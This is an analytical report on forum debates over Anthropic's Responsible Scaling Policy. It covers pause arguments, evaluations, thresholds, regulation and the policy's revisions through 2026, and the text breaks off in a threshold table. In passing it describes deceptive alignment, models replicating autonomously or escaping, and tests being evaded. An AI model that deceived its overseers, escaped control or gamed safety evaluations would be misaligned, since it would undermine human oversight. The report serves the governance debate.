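# How LessWrong and the EA Forum have judged Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

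## The policy, its versions and the two forums

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary document in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, sets out how it plans to prevent catastrophes as its models become more capable. The company published the first version in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Users of two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), have argued over it throughout. Many AI safety researchers write there, including some Anthropic employees. Some of these writers see the policy as a workable way to pause AI development when it gets dangerous, while others think it provides cover for continuing that development.

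The policy deals only with catastrophic risk, and the meaning of that term has changed. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) gave rough figures, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, for harm that an AI model directly causes and that could not happen without it. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no figures. A footnote gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and Anthropic says there that it uses the term in its plain meaning.

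### Scaling that depends on tests

"Scaling" narrowly means training AI models with more computing power and data, but in these debates it usually means improving their capabilities by any method. A responsible scaling policy makes the next step depend on test results. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called this "evaluation-gated scaling" in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023).

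The developer first lists which abilities would be dangerous and which protections each one requires, then tests its models at intervals. If a model is well short of a dangerous ability, work continues. If the model has reached it, or the developer can no longer rule that out, the developer cannot train or release anything further until the protections are in place. Promises of this form are called if-then commitments. Under one that appears in several versions of Anthropic's policy, if a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon with catastrophic potential, then a particular set of safeguards must be in place. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the whole document as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk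 acceptable.

ARC Evals, a small group outside Anthropic that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) in 2023 in consultation with several parties. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, spent months of that year helping to get such policies adopted. ARC Evals has since become an independent nonprofit called METR. Most forum posts quote its definition. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an RSP specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling until the protections improve.

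ARC Evals (now METR), the group that invented RSPs, was more optimistic about them in the text that circulated on LessWrong in September 2023 than in the copy on its own site. The LessWrong text, *Responsible Scaling Policies*, presented RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. In the copy on METR's site, the group expects good RSPs, if widely adopted, to reduce the risk significantly compared with business as usual, but it also expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient and calls RSPs a first step that concerned companies could take by themselves.

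Responsible scaling policies appealed to people partly because, as the EA Forum reference post *The current state of RSPs* explains, those who disagree about when the warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond when they do. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. About a year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had something similar, and several more companies had promised one.

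An early objection to the name "responsible scaling", which appears in Mowshowitz's *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), is that it assumes scaling can be done responsibly and that an AI company should continue to scale by default. The same passage also criticises the conflation of Anthropic's actual document, then the only real example, with the ideal policy that people at ARC Evals had in mind. The distinction matters because Anthropic's text could be flawed even if the ideal policy is sound. Below, "the RSP" means Anthropic's policy, and "RSPs" means policies of this type at any company.

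### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic organised its version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the introduction that many newcomers read first, lists four levels in the 2023 policy. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for systems with early signs of dangerous abilities. A model at this level might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be too unreliable to be useful or contain only what a search engine could find. Anthropic classed its own models at the time as ASL-2.

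ASL-3 began where a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or where it showed low-level autonomy. ASL-4 was mostly a placeholder, which Anthropic expected to involve another large increase in both misuse risk and autonomy. The company committed to working out the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't reliably appear together.

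In the first version, an ASL described both how dangerous a model was and how well the company had to guard it. Anthropic separated the two in October 2024. Since then, "capability threshold" has referred to a dangerous ability, and "ASL" to a set of safeguards. ASL-3, for instance, had a security standard, meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a deployment standard, meant to stop users from misusing the model.

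In February 2026 Anthropic again narrowed its use of the levels, which now cover only protections it already maintains on existing models. It promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are. For more capable future models, it no longer lists controls in advance, an approach it found "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the kind of safety argument a developer should make. The current policy therefore has no ASL-4 checklist that people could use to hold the company to account.

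This makes old forum posts easy to misread. Writers in 2023 used "an ASL-3 model" to mean a dangerous model, while writers in 2025 who said a model "is under ASL-3" meant that it had certain protections around it.

### Nine versions

The dates and changes below follow the changelog that Anthropic prints at the back of the policy.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, built on AI Safety Levels |
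| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Rewrite: splits capability thresholds from safeguards and makes the testing rules less specific |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and divides the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrite: separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
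| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewords the automated-research threshold again; narrows the group of staff who see unredacted Risk Reports |

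Risk Reports are public assessments of the danger from Anthropic's models, due every three to six months. Version 3.0 introduced them together with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated, nonbinding safety goals. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees that elects part of Anthropic's board. Since version 3.2, it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. It has no veto over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

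The version numbers are a poor guide to how much the policy changed. Anthropic (2026) lists version 2.2 as a minor revision. It amended only one footnote, but that footnote determined which thieves the company's security had to be able to stop. Anthropic's list also describes the April 2026 edits as two clarifications that leave the substance largely unchanged, but the policy's own changelog includes "some substantive changes" to the automated-research threshold. Three months later the company rewrote that threshold again, saying it had proven difficult to define precisely.

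On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met that threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Two days later, Zinner (2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) looked for a separate announcement and found none. The newest dated entry on the company's policy page was a Risk Report from August, so version 3.4 of the policy was still the latest.

Some of what Anthropic does about the pace of AI falls outside the RSP. At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve its alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes the company's recent voluntary steps as ones it hopes "to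 formalize over time".

### LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong, a discussion site since 2009, grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality and the danger of AI. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs it. The EA Forum belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism and serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them have made AI risk a priority. Anyone can register on either site, but the threads about Anthropic draw a fairly narrow crowd of safety researchers, policy people, AI company staff, grantmakers and long-standing amateurs.

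The two sites share software and, to a large extent, authors. Many writers publish the same post on both. ARC Evals' text appeared on both, as did AISafety.info's introduction and Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a long personal defence of version 3.0. Each copy has its own comments and votes, and a search across both forums makes the literature look bigger than it is because these posts appear twice. Other posts are copies of things published elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, an independent writer whose long commentaries on AI recur in this report, reposts to LessWrong from a personal blog. Both forums also have "quick takes", short untitled notes that need less polish than a post. They suit news of small changes, such as an edited footnote, and can draw longer comment threads than full posts do.

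Readers use karma votes to show how much they value a post or comment, and agreement votes to show whether they think it is right. LessWrong has agreement votes on comments and quick takes but not on full posts. A comment with high karma and a negative agreement score is one that readers valued but thought was mistaken, which a single score would hide.

Both numbers are weighted totals rather than headcounts. A vote from a user with a lot of karma counts for more than a newcomer's, and anyone can cast a "strong" vote that counts for more still, so a total of 40 could come from a few established users or a few dozen new ones. Votes are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many came from Anthropic employees or from people who campaign against the company. The votes also come only from people who happened to open the thread.

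Karma on a full LessWrong post doesn't measure agreement with it. The site's index page for the subject, *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), lists Hubinger's defence of RSPs, from October 2023, with 164 points and Mowshowitz's examination of them, from that December, with 49. Timing and length may explain some of the gap, since Hubinger's post came out less than four weeks after Anthropic's policy, when the subject was fresh, while Mowshowitz's came later and is a 37-minute read. Some of Hubinger's points also probably came from people who thought he was wrong and wanted the argument to happen. Votes are better evidence of opinion when comparing comments in a single thread that are about the same age and were seen by the same readers, but even then they only show what that thread's readers thought.

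The small number of writers is a bigger problem than the voting. The names on that index page (Hubinger, Mowshowitz, Zach Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds) appear repeatedly. Mowshowitz assessed the idea at length in 2023 and responded to version 3.0 in two parts in 2026. Karnofsky wrote about such policies in 2023 and defended the rewrite in 2026, when commenters quoted his earlier post to him. "LessWrong thought" often means that five or six people who had been having the same argument for three years thought so, along with an unknown number of readers who voted without commenting.

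### Who has a stake

Several of those people have a stake in how the policy is judged. Hubinger, for example, works at Anthropic and helped draft the policy, which *RSPs are pauses done right* defends.

Karnofsky was one of the people who did most to spread the original idea of RSPs. When promoting them in 2023, Karnofsky declared a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the development of version 3.0. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments that version 3.0 abandoned.

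METR helped devise RSPs and now reviews how Anthropic applies its own, so it has some reason to want the approach to succeed. It still seems willing to criticize Anthropic. Zinner reports that METR found the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report understated how fast the company's AI progress was accelerating.

The critics have projects of their own. Oliver Habryka, one of the policy's most persistent opponents in the comments, heads Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management against a method it prefers to RSPs. Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for the outright halt that RSPs were partly meant to make unnecessary. Unlike employees with equity, none of them stands to gain from Anthropic's share price, but a critic whose organisation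 exists to offer an alternative also has something to lose if the policy works.

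## Would a conditional pause work better than a pause now?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies carried on. By mid-October, when LessWrong users were arguing over Anthropic's new policy, the site's front page linked to pause protests in seven countries. Most of them wanted AI development to slow down, but they disagreed about whether to demand an immediate pause or a promise to pause later if tests showed that a model was dangerous and the safeguards weren't ready.

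### The case for a promise

Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* made the fullest case for the promise. It comes down to five claims:

1. Anyone who wants a pause, as opposed to a permanent stop, must have some condition in mind for ending it.
2. A company or a government can write that condition into a policy today, next to the test results that would start the pause.
3. Testers can already find out whether a model is capable of something catastrophic, and that is enough for as long as models couldn't take over from humans.
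4. Before models get that capable, researchers will learn how to check that a model is safe, or else the policy will hold companies back until they do.
5. Companies will adopt such policies voluntarily, and governments will then impose them on everyone.

Hubinger distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. Hubinger thought careful engineers could run capability evaluations reliably if they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the task in question. Nobody could yet run a reliable safety evaluation, and Hubinger wanted policies to state explicitly that the one needed for the most capable models was still missing. To pass that test, a developer would one day have to show that it understood its model's inner workings well enough to rule out deceptive alignment, in which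 a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. A company that couldn't show this would have to move resources from scaling to interpretability, the study of those inner workings.

Much of the appeal of a conditional pause, as Hubinger described it, was political. Companies give up hypothetical future profits more readily than present ones, so they might agree now to a rule that would only restrict them later. People who doubted that language models would ever become dangerous could agree too, because if they were right the rule would never apply. And if 80% of an industry already followed a safety standard, the obvious next step for a government would be to require it of the other 20%. Even someone who wanted a full stop should campaign for an RSP whose thresholds are essentially impossible to meet. Hubinger presented this as one way things could go well, not as a forecast.

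Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had set up ARC Evals, was more guarded in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought that in an ideal world, pausing immediately would be safest, and that a global, lasting, enforced pause that also covered chip production would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs. He was more doubtful about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, because chips would pile up in the meantime, letting developers catch up faster afterwards, and some of the work would move to countries with laxer rules. One EA Forum commenter rejected the point about chips because the research group AI Impacts had looked for historical cases of such an "overhang" and found none.

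Christiano guessed that a very good RSP, well implemented, could cut the risk about tenfold. Christiano explained in a comment that if alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) turns out to be extremely difficult, such a policy would force a much longer pause, but only if evidence of the difficulty appears before the catastrophe. The tenfold figure reflects how likely Christiano thought such early evidence was, which implies usable warning in roughly nine cases out of ten. The estimate was not for the policy Anthropic had published, which Christiano called a significant step with a long way to go.

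In *We're Not Ready*, published that autumn, Karnofsky said he expected a much broader consensus for conditional pausing than for pausing immediately, which would make good regulation easier to get. Christiano also expected voluntary policies to make regulation easier, and would otherwise have had significant reservations about them. All three arguments therefore depended on Hubinger's last claim, that governments would take over what the companies had started.

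### Who has to show what before work resumes

Hubinger wrote that nobody was advocating the six-month pause in the FLI letter. A commenter on the post was "very much willing to defend that", and Hubinger asked how much longer than six months the pause should last, since the letter said "at least". The commenter conceded that the conditions for ending it might well look like an RSP, but wanted the moratorium first, lasting until such policies had wide international acceptance. The commenter argued that nobody's intuition was good enough to put the chance of extinction below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power, and that 1% of everyone alive is 80 million people.

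Hubinger replied that substantial existential risk from the next generation of models would be very surprising, and that if it did exist, "we've mostly already lost", because no regulation could be ready in time. Several generations have been released since without a catastrophe, which fits Hubinger's guess but can't refute a claim of a 1% chance.

Another defender of the letter said that Hubinger had missed its main point, which was the burden of proof. The letter's pause would last until somebody had shown that continuing was safe, and it might turn out that nobody could. This defender argued that someone outside the company should decide when to end a pause, because the company would be under the same competitive pressure to end it as it had been to avoid it. A third commenter proposed resuming once the scientific community has a much clearer idea of how to build artificial general intelligence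 (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) without a large risk of extinction. This commenter thought a pause has to stay vague because nobody can yet turn that condition into a benchmark.

I think these replies seriously weaken the claim that pause advocates had no condition in mind. They had one, though neither it nor the condition in Hubinger's plan was testable. The proposals differ in that, while no testable condition exists, developers wait under the letter but keep building under an RSP until a capability test gives them a reason to stop.

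Hubinger also preferred a conditional pause because he thought it was more realistic. One commenter replied that governments do sometimes adopt policies that make their citizens poorer, without a rigorous cost-benefit analysis. Another objected that the odds of a moratorium depend partly on what influential people say about it, so a moratorium becomes less realistic if the leading companies keep calling it unrealistic. Eight days before Hubinger's post, Amodei had described an indefinite pause on a podcast as an extreme position that "doesn't make much sense to me either". Hubinger welcomed people pushing for strong measures but wanted them to ask for something more specific.

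### Dangers that nobody thought to test for

Hubinger called capability testing "mostly a solved problem in theory". A critic in the thread replied that this was true only relative to the techniques testers currently knew. To rule out misuse, testers would have to get as much out of a model as anyone could later with better tools. If no tester had thought of chain-of-thought prompting, for example, where the user has the model write out its reasoning step by step, they would have missed abilities the model already had. The critic said that testing can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that Anthropic's policy didn't discuss how often a dangerous model would look harmless.

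Hubinger answered that a company could test often, including during training, and limit how far it scaled beyond the last model it had properly tested. The tests would then catch dangerous abilities as long as those abilities grew somewhat continuously. Hubinger also expected dangerous abilities to be highly correlated, so that measuring any of them would give warning of the rest, but admitted that correlated abilities might also arrive all at once. Another commenter expected the correlation to break down as soon as it mattered, because a company that needs to pass a test will suppress the ability being tested.

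The correlation argument has not held up, and Anthropic rejected it in March 2025. Hubinger had said in 2023 that researchers could check for the correlation and change course if it wasn't there, so the argument's failure didn't defeat the plan. It did mean testers had to think of each danger separately.

Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, discussed whether safety tests would be reliable under an RSP in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023). Greenblatt thought evaluators could tell when a model's chance of causing an existential catastrophe passed 1%, without being extremely conservative. Habryka agreed that this might work for a model picked at random, but didn't expect any available safety benchmark to stay reliable under an RSP, because companies with billions of dollars at stake would be actively trying to get past it. Greenblatt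 agreed that benchmarks for when to move forward were "very tricky", and defended only the tests for when to become worried.

One commenter in Hubinger's thread feared that demands for concrete tests would lead AI safety researchers to measure what they could, and that everyone would come away thinking they understood more than they did. The commenter had seen something similar among neuroscientists studying attention, who published papers on reaction times and brain waves because they could measure them, but admitted in private that they had basically no idea what attention was. Hubinger thought it unfair to criticise a plan for assuming a solution to an unsolved problem, since every plan for a good outcome has to. Another commenter replied that this defence works only when the assumption is stated openly. Hubinger did state it openly in the post, so the criticism applies better to the company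 documents.

Anthropic has had trouble establishing whether the risk from its models is high or low. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that the company switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough to persuade governments to act. An inconclusive result like this can't serve as the warning Christiano hoped for, which needs to be convincing as well as early.

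### Risk management and the 1% figure

Siméon Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) criticizes the whole approach, arguing that other dangerous industries already had a better method. They decide how much risk is acceptable, list everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each item is, reduce the risks until they are acceptable, keep monitoring, and report to the people exposed. The post argues that RSPs skip the first step and do the second unsystematically. They start from certain abilities that tests can measure, without specifying what probability of disaster those abilities imply or what probability would be tolerable.

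Campos cited Anthropic's first policy, which said that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world after escaping. That could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If the model did escape, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs to have a theoretical rate of core damage of no more than once in 10,000 years. ARC Evals' suggested threshold for bioweapons was also imprecise. It applied when a model could bring most people with a life sciences degree up to the level of a specialist, and Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of them got there.

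One objection is that nobody understands AI models well enough to quantify their risks. Campos replied that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had very few accidents to count, and that they became more careful by making estimates anyway. But Campos also wrote that we can calculate the risks of a nuclear plant because we know how it works, and we don't know how AI models work, so early estimates for AI would be much less reliable than those for reactors.

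Campos asked "some forecasters and AI safety researchers around me" for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, given how poorly people could then measure capabilities. Several answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. Campos didn't say how many people answered or how they were chosen. Later in the post, Campos restated the figure as a 1% level of "catastrophic risks", a broader category than extinction, and used it to suggest that "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name. The estimate is close to worthless as a measurement, but Campos also proposed a proper one, in which an independent body would choose a panel of forecasters and risk experts and publish their method and results.

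Still, the complaint about the name doesn't depend on the survey. Christiano, a supporter, thought it reasonable to say that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction isn't "responsible". He also acknowledged that a more pessimistic person might put the chance of a global catastrophe above 10% even if every developer had a very good RSP. Greenblatt, a little more pessimistic than Christiano, expected good policies to cut risk perhaps fivefold and leave it above 1%.

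Hubinger replied on both forums that Campos had spent nearly the whole essay arguing that current RSPs were insufficient, which Hubinger already accepted. Hubinger thought the important question was whether adopting them now would make better regulation easier or harder to get. Campos had given that question only one paragraph, which said that too little time was left to keep revising the rules. Hubinger disagreed, expecting that as AI grew more important to the economy, "new policy windows will keep arising in rapid succession".

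Campos also doubted that companies would raise their ambitions after a modest first version, and asked for an example of any industry that had done so within five years. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, so on that point its policy became less ambitious.

### What policymakers would take away

The most developed complaint in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right* was that policymakers would be reassured. The commenter wrote that a good RSP would specify the tests, the response to each score, the safeguards, and the reasons to expect those safeguards to work, whereas the real ones amounted to a promise to have good safety techniques later. Supporters could describe the good version when promoting RSPs, then say "it's only a first step" when challenged. The commenter would have been happier if Anthropic and ARC Evals had said that their commitments were clearly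 insufficient, that the world might need to pause for decades, and that they would strongly prefer government intervention.

Another participant answered that nobody had written the good version because nobody knew how. The commenter agreed, and said that governments should be told exactly that. Hubinger shared the worry about policies that would look adequate to a government without being adequate, and hoped that public pressure would improve them. The charge remained a prediction, since nobody in the thread pointed to a policymaker who had been misled.

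Some of the suggested changes were practical. Joe Collman wanted to drop "scaling" from the name and call the document a "responsible training and deployment policy". In the same comment, he proposed separate documents for what a company would do alone and what it would do if others were bound by the same rules. He thought that if the two looked identical, the company had got something wrong. Campos likewise wanted every RSP to refer to another document that set out which measures would be sufficient, so that governments could enact them.

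Anthropic adopted a very similar split in version 3.0. The critics had wanted it so that nobody would mistake the company's plans for an adequate standard. The split made the document clearer, but the same revision weakened Anthropic's commitment by removing the promise to pause.

### A long pause, a good policy or a weak pause

A Redwood Research author in Hubinger's thread ranked RSPs between two kinds of pause: "hardcore pauses are better than RSPs and RSPs are considerably better than weak pauses". A hardcore pause would first stop progress in hardware, including a temporary halt to making Nvidia's H100 chips, then progress in algorithms, and only then scaling. It would initially last about 20 years and need heavy international coordination. In a weak pause, a lab would only stop scaling, so chips and algorithms would keep improving.

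The same author thought, with low confidence, that pushing for labs to pause was probably slightly harmful at the time, and preferred to press them for good RSPs while also working on strong government policy. This ranking helps explain why people with similar fears disagreed. An RSP seemed feeble to people who compared it with a 20-year global halt, but clearly better to those who had in mind a six-month pause by one or two companies. The ranking doesn't settle how much effort to put into the best option when it is also the least likely.

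In *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, Habryka proposed keeping the conditional promise and dropping the rest. Companies would publish "Conditional Pause Commitments" stating when they would stop and resume, and outsiders would criticise these commitments. Greenblatt agreed that this was a better term and concept, but pointed out that it left out the safeguards, which partly determine when a pause is necessary.

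Greenblatt and Habryka both saw Anthropic's policy as a promise to settle the most important questions later, because it didn't yet specify the tests and safeguards for ASL-4. Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 60% that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 evaluations and some specific safeguards within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 first, and Habryka roughly agreed. Habryka was more worried about the other 40%, in which the policy got people "off of Anthropic's back" but the promised standards never appeared. He thought that by then so many safety researchers might depend on good relations with AI companies that few would be free to object. Greenblatt's response was to withhold full endorsement until the ASL-4 standards appeared, but Habryka expected this to have less influence each year.

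### Did company policies become law?

By early 2025 some of Hubinger's sympathisers had revised their opinion. In a retrospective review under the post, one reader found it mostly reasonable but distinguished two versions of its title claim. The reviewer thought "Voluntary RSPs are pauses done right" was wrong, because companies were unlikely to pause alone until they reached a reasonable level of safety, but that "RSPs via (international) regulation are pauses done right" could be roughly right. The reviewer no longer saw a likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt a reasonable policy in time, and noted that even Anthropic hadn't yet added its ASL-4 requirements.

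Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's voluntary commitments would at some point force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, which provided a crude test of those commitments. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the market was at about 0% by April 2026. The policy did not cause the training delay that Amodei disclosed that November.

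Replying to Habryka under Karnofsky's 2026 post, Hubinger said that people should now "downweight" the original case for RSPs, because it had depended heavily on RSPs being turned into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. The 2023 post supports this description. Government adoption was a step in its success story, and Hubinger asked readers to campaign for mandatory policies.

Yet governments did adopt part of the idea. According to GovAI, frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, which Mowshowitz counts among the good results of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky says that "have an RSP-ish policy" makes up a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing. But he knew of no law that came close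 to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, probably comes nearest to turning RSPs into regulation. Its signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. A commenter who returned to Hubinger's post years later said that the world had got RSPs as voluntary commitments and not really as regulation, except "maybe" in the EU code.

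Hubinger correctly expected that voluntary practice could become law, but he was wrong about which parts would. Legislators required companies to write and publish policies, which the larger ones were already doing. Karnofsky now argues that, in general, it is much easier in the present political climate to require what developers already do than something none of them does. No developer had ever paused under an RSP, so legislators had no such practice to copy.

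Karnofsky blames the shortfall mainly on politics. RSPs appeared when hopes for strict regulation were near their peak, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit and a US executive order on AI, and anyone extrapolating from that year would have expected a very different 2026. This explains the failure but doesn't fully excuse the plan, because its supporters had recommended it over an immediate pause as the realistic option, and it needed more political will than there was.

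### Where the people and money went

In a long 2026 comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka argued that the conditional plan had also used up the resources for an alternative. About three years earlier, Habryka wrote, the AI safety community had faced a choice. It could tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and ask them to slow it down, or it could ask for "if-then" commitments, which would apply only once a model proved dangerous. Habryka wrote that most of the community's resources went into the conditional plan, above all through the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, whose tests were supposed to show when a model was dangerous. Habryka now called if-then commitments "dead", writing that no company or country had really signed up and that the few that tried had regretted it.

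When someone objected that this exaggerated the share of effort, Habryka put it at around 60% of talent and funding. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, disputed the account of METR. Barnes said its purpose had been fairly constant. It aimed to keep assessing how dangerous current AI systems are, as an independent body that can advise the world and act as a counterweight to the companies. Barnes acknowledged that METR might have emphasised conditional commitments more in the past. On talent, Barnes said only two or three of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety.

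Another commenter answered by naming 14 METR staff who had been around AI safety for years. Barnes went through each name, noting that some had been grantmakers or students and others had worked on safety only part-time. Barnes then listed more than two dozen experienced safety researchers who had gone to Anthropic, a far larger drain on the field. The commenter still thought the original claim was an overstatement. Habryka thought technical experience was the wrong thing to count, because people who could found organisations or talk to the public were scarcer. METR's hiring matters more by that measure, but nobody counted those people.

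Karnofsky thought the emphasis on evaluations came before if-then commitments and had always attracted more resources than they did, for reasons that didn't depend on those commitments. Habryka replied that almost half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic, where the RSP had organised most safety work in 2024 and 2025. Karnofsky said this didn't sound "remotely right". He thought the policy had given a lot of that work a framework, but that most of it would have made sense anyway. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated the ratios, and guessed that the RSP was responsible for 15–20% of the work at Anthropic.

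That concession makes the 60% hard to defend. If half the field is at Anthropic and a fifth of its work came from the policy, that work is a tenth of the field's total. The total reaches 60% only if everyone outside the company was working on conditional commitments. The figure might still be right if it leaves out the AI companies, as one of Habryka's comments seems to. It also includes funding, for which neither side gave numbers. It is plausible, and not refuted by Barnes's figures, that conditional commitments took up a lot of effort that could have gone into asking for a slowdown, which is a more modest claim.

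It is harder to say whether that effort would have achieved more elsewhere. Karnofsky had seen roughly no appetite for slowing AI down immediately, and thought the past three years counted even more against "pause now" than against RSPs. Karnofsky also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake compared with one at the point the original RSP implied, because researchers would have missed a lot of useful learning and the pause would have prevented almost no catastrophic risk.

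Habryka called this a strawman, saying the alternative had always been anything that would slow progress step by step, such as legal liability for harm, limits on data centres, taxes on chips, and telling policymakers plainly that AI could cause human extinction, rather than a sudden halt in 2023. Habryka's best example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms and that the governor vetoed in 2024. The example is imperfect because the bill also required developers to write and follow safety protocols much like RSPs. Habryka also cited proposals in Congress to halt data centre construction, and counted the EU AI Act as closer to direct regulation because its duties apply whether or not a model has failed a test. These examples don't show that three years of lobbying for a slowdown would have worked, but the conditional plan's record isn't good enough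 to rule it out.

Mowshowitz agreed with Habryka on the central point, writing that the evaluations were meant to be the "if" that triggered a "then", and that such commitments are now known not to work. In the thread itself, one commenter told Habryka that "your perspective on RSPs aged better than mine" and planned to write more about the mistake, but still disagreed with significant parts of Habryka's comment. The commenter was comparing the views the two had expressed in a single linked post. If that post is the 2023 dialogue, which fits the description, the commenter was probably Greenblatt. Anthropic never completely fulfilled the promise discussed in that dialogue to specify safeguards later. It activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025 with the ASL-4 safeguards still largely unspecified, and the next year it stopped listing safeguards for future models in advance.

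## Thresholds: which abilities were meant to trigger stronger safeguards

Anthropic's definitions of the abilities that called for stronger safeguards determined whether it would ever have to pause. It changed those definitions in six of the eight revisions of the policy. By November 2026, when the company announced that it had met one of the most serious thresholds, little remained of the wording that forum users had argued over in 2023.

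### From levels to named abilities

In version 1.0, a model could reach ASL-3 by showing low-level autonomy, which meant "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to spread to other computers and keep running there without human help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the company chose this partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the dangers. ASL-4 was still a placeholder, which Anthropic promised to define "by the time we reach ASL-3". Nobody in 2023 knew much about models two levels up, so the plan was reasonable if the company kept to the timetable.

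In October 2024, Anthropic switched to named capability thresholds. One covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a new one covered AI that could significantly advance AI development. Replication became a "checkpoint" rather than a trigger, because Anthropic no longer thought the level it had originally set would justify ASL-3 safeguards. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would do more testing and speed up its preparations, but stronger safeguards wouldn't follow automatically.

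In March 2025, Version 2.1 added a second weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two, for a total of four thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from six weeks later, has the same four.

| Threshold | Ability | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | "Significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3 security and deployment standards |
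| CBRN-4 | "Substantially uplift" the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme | Expected to be ASL-4, with details to follow |
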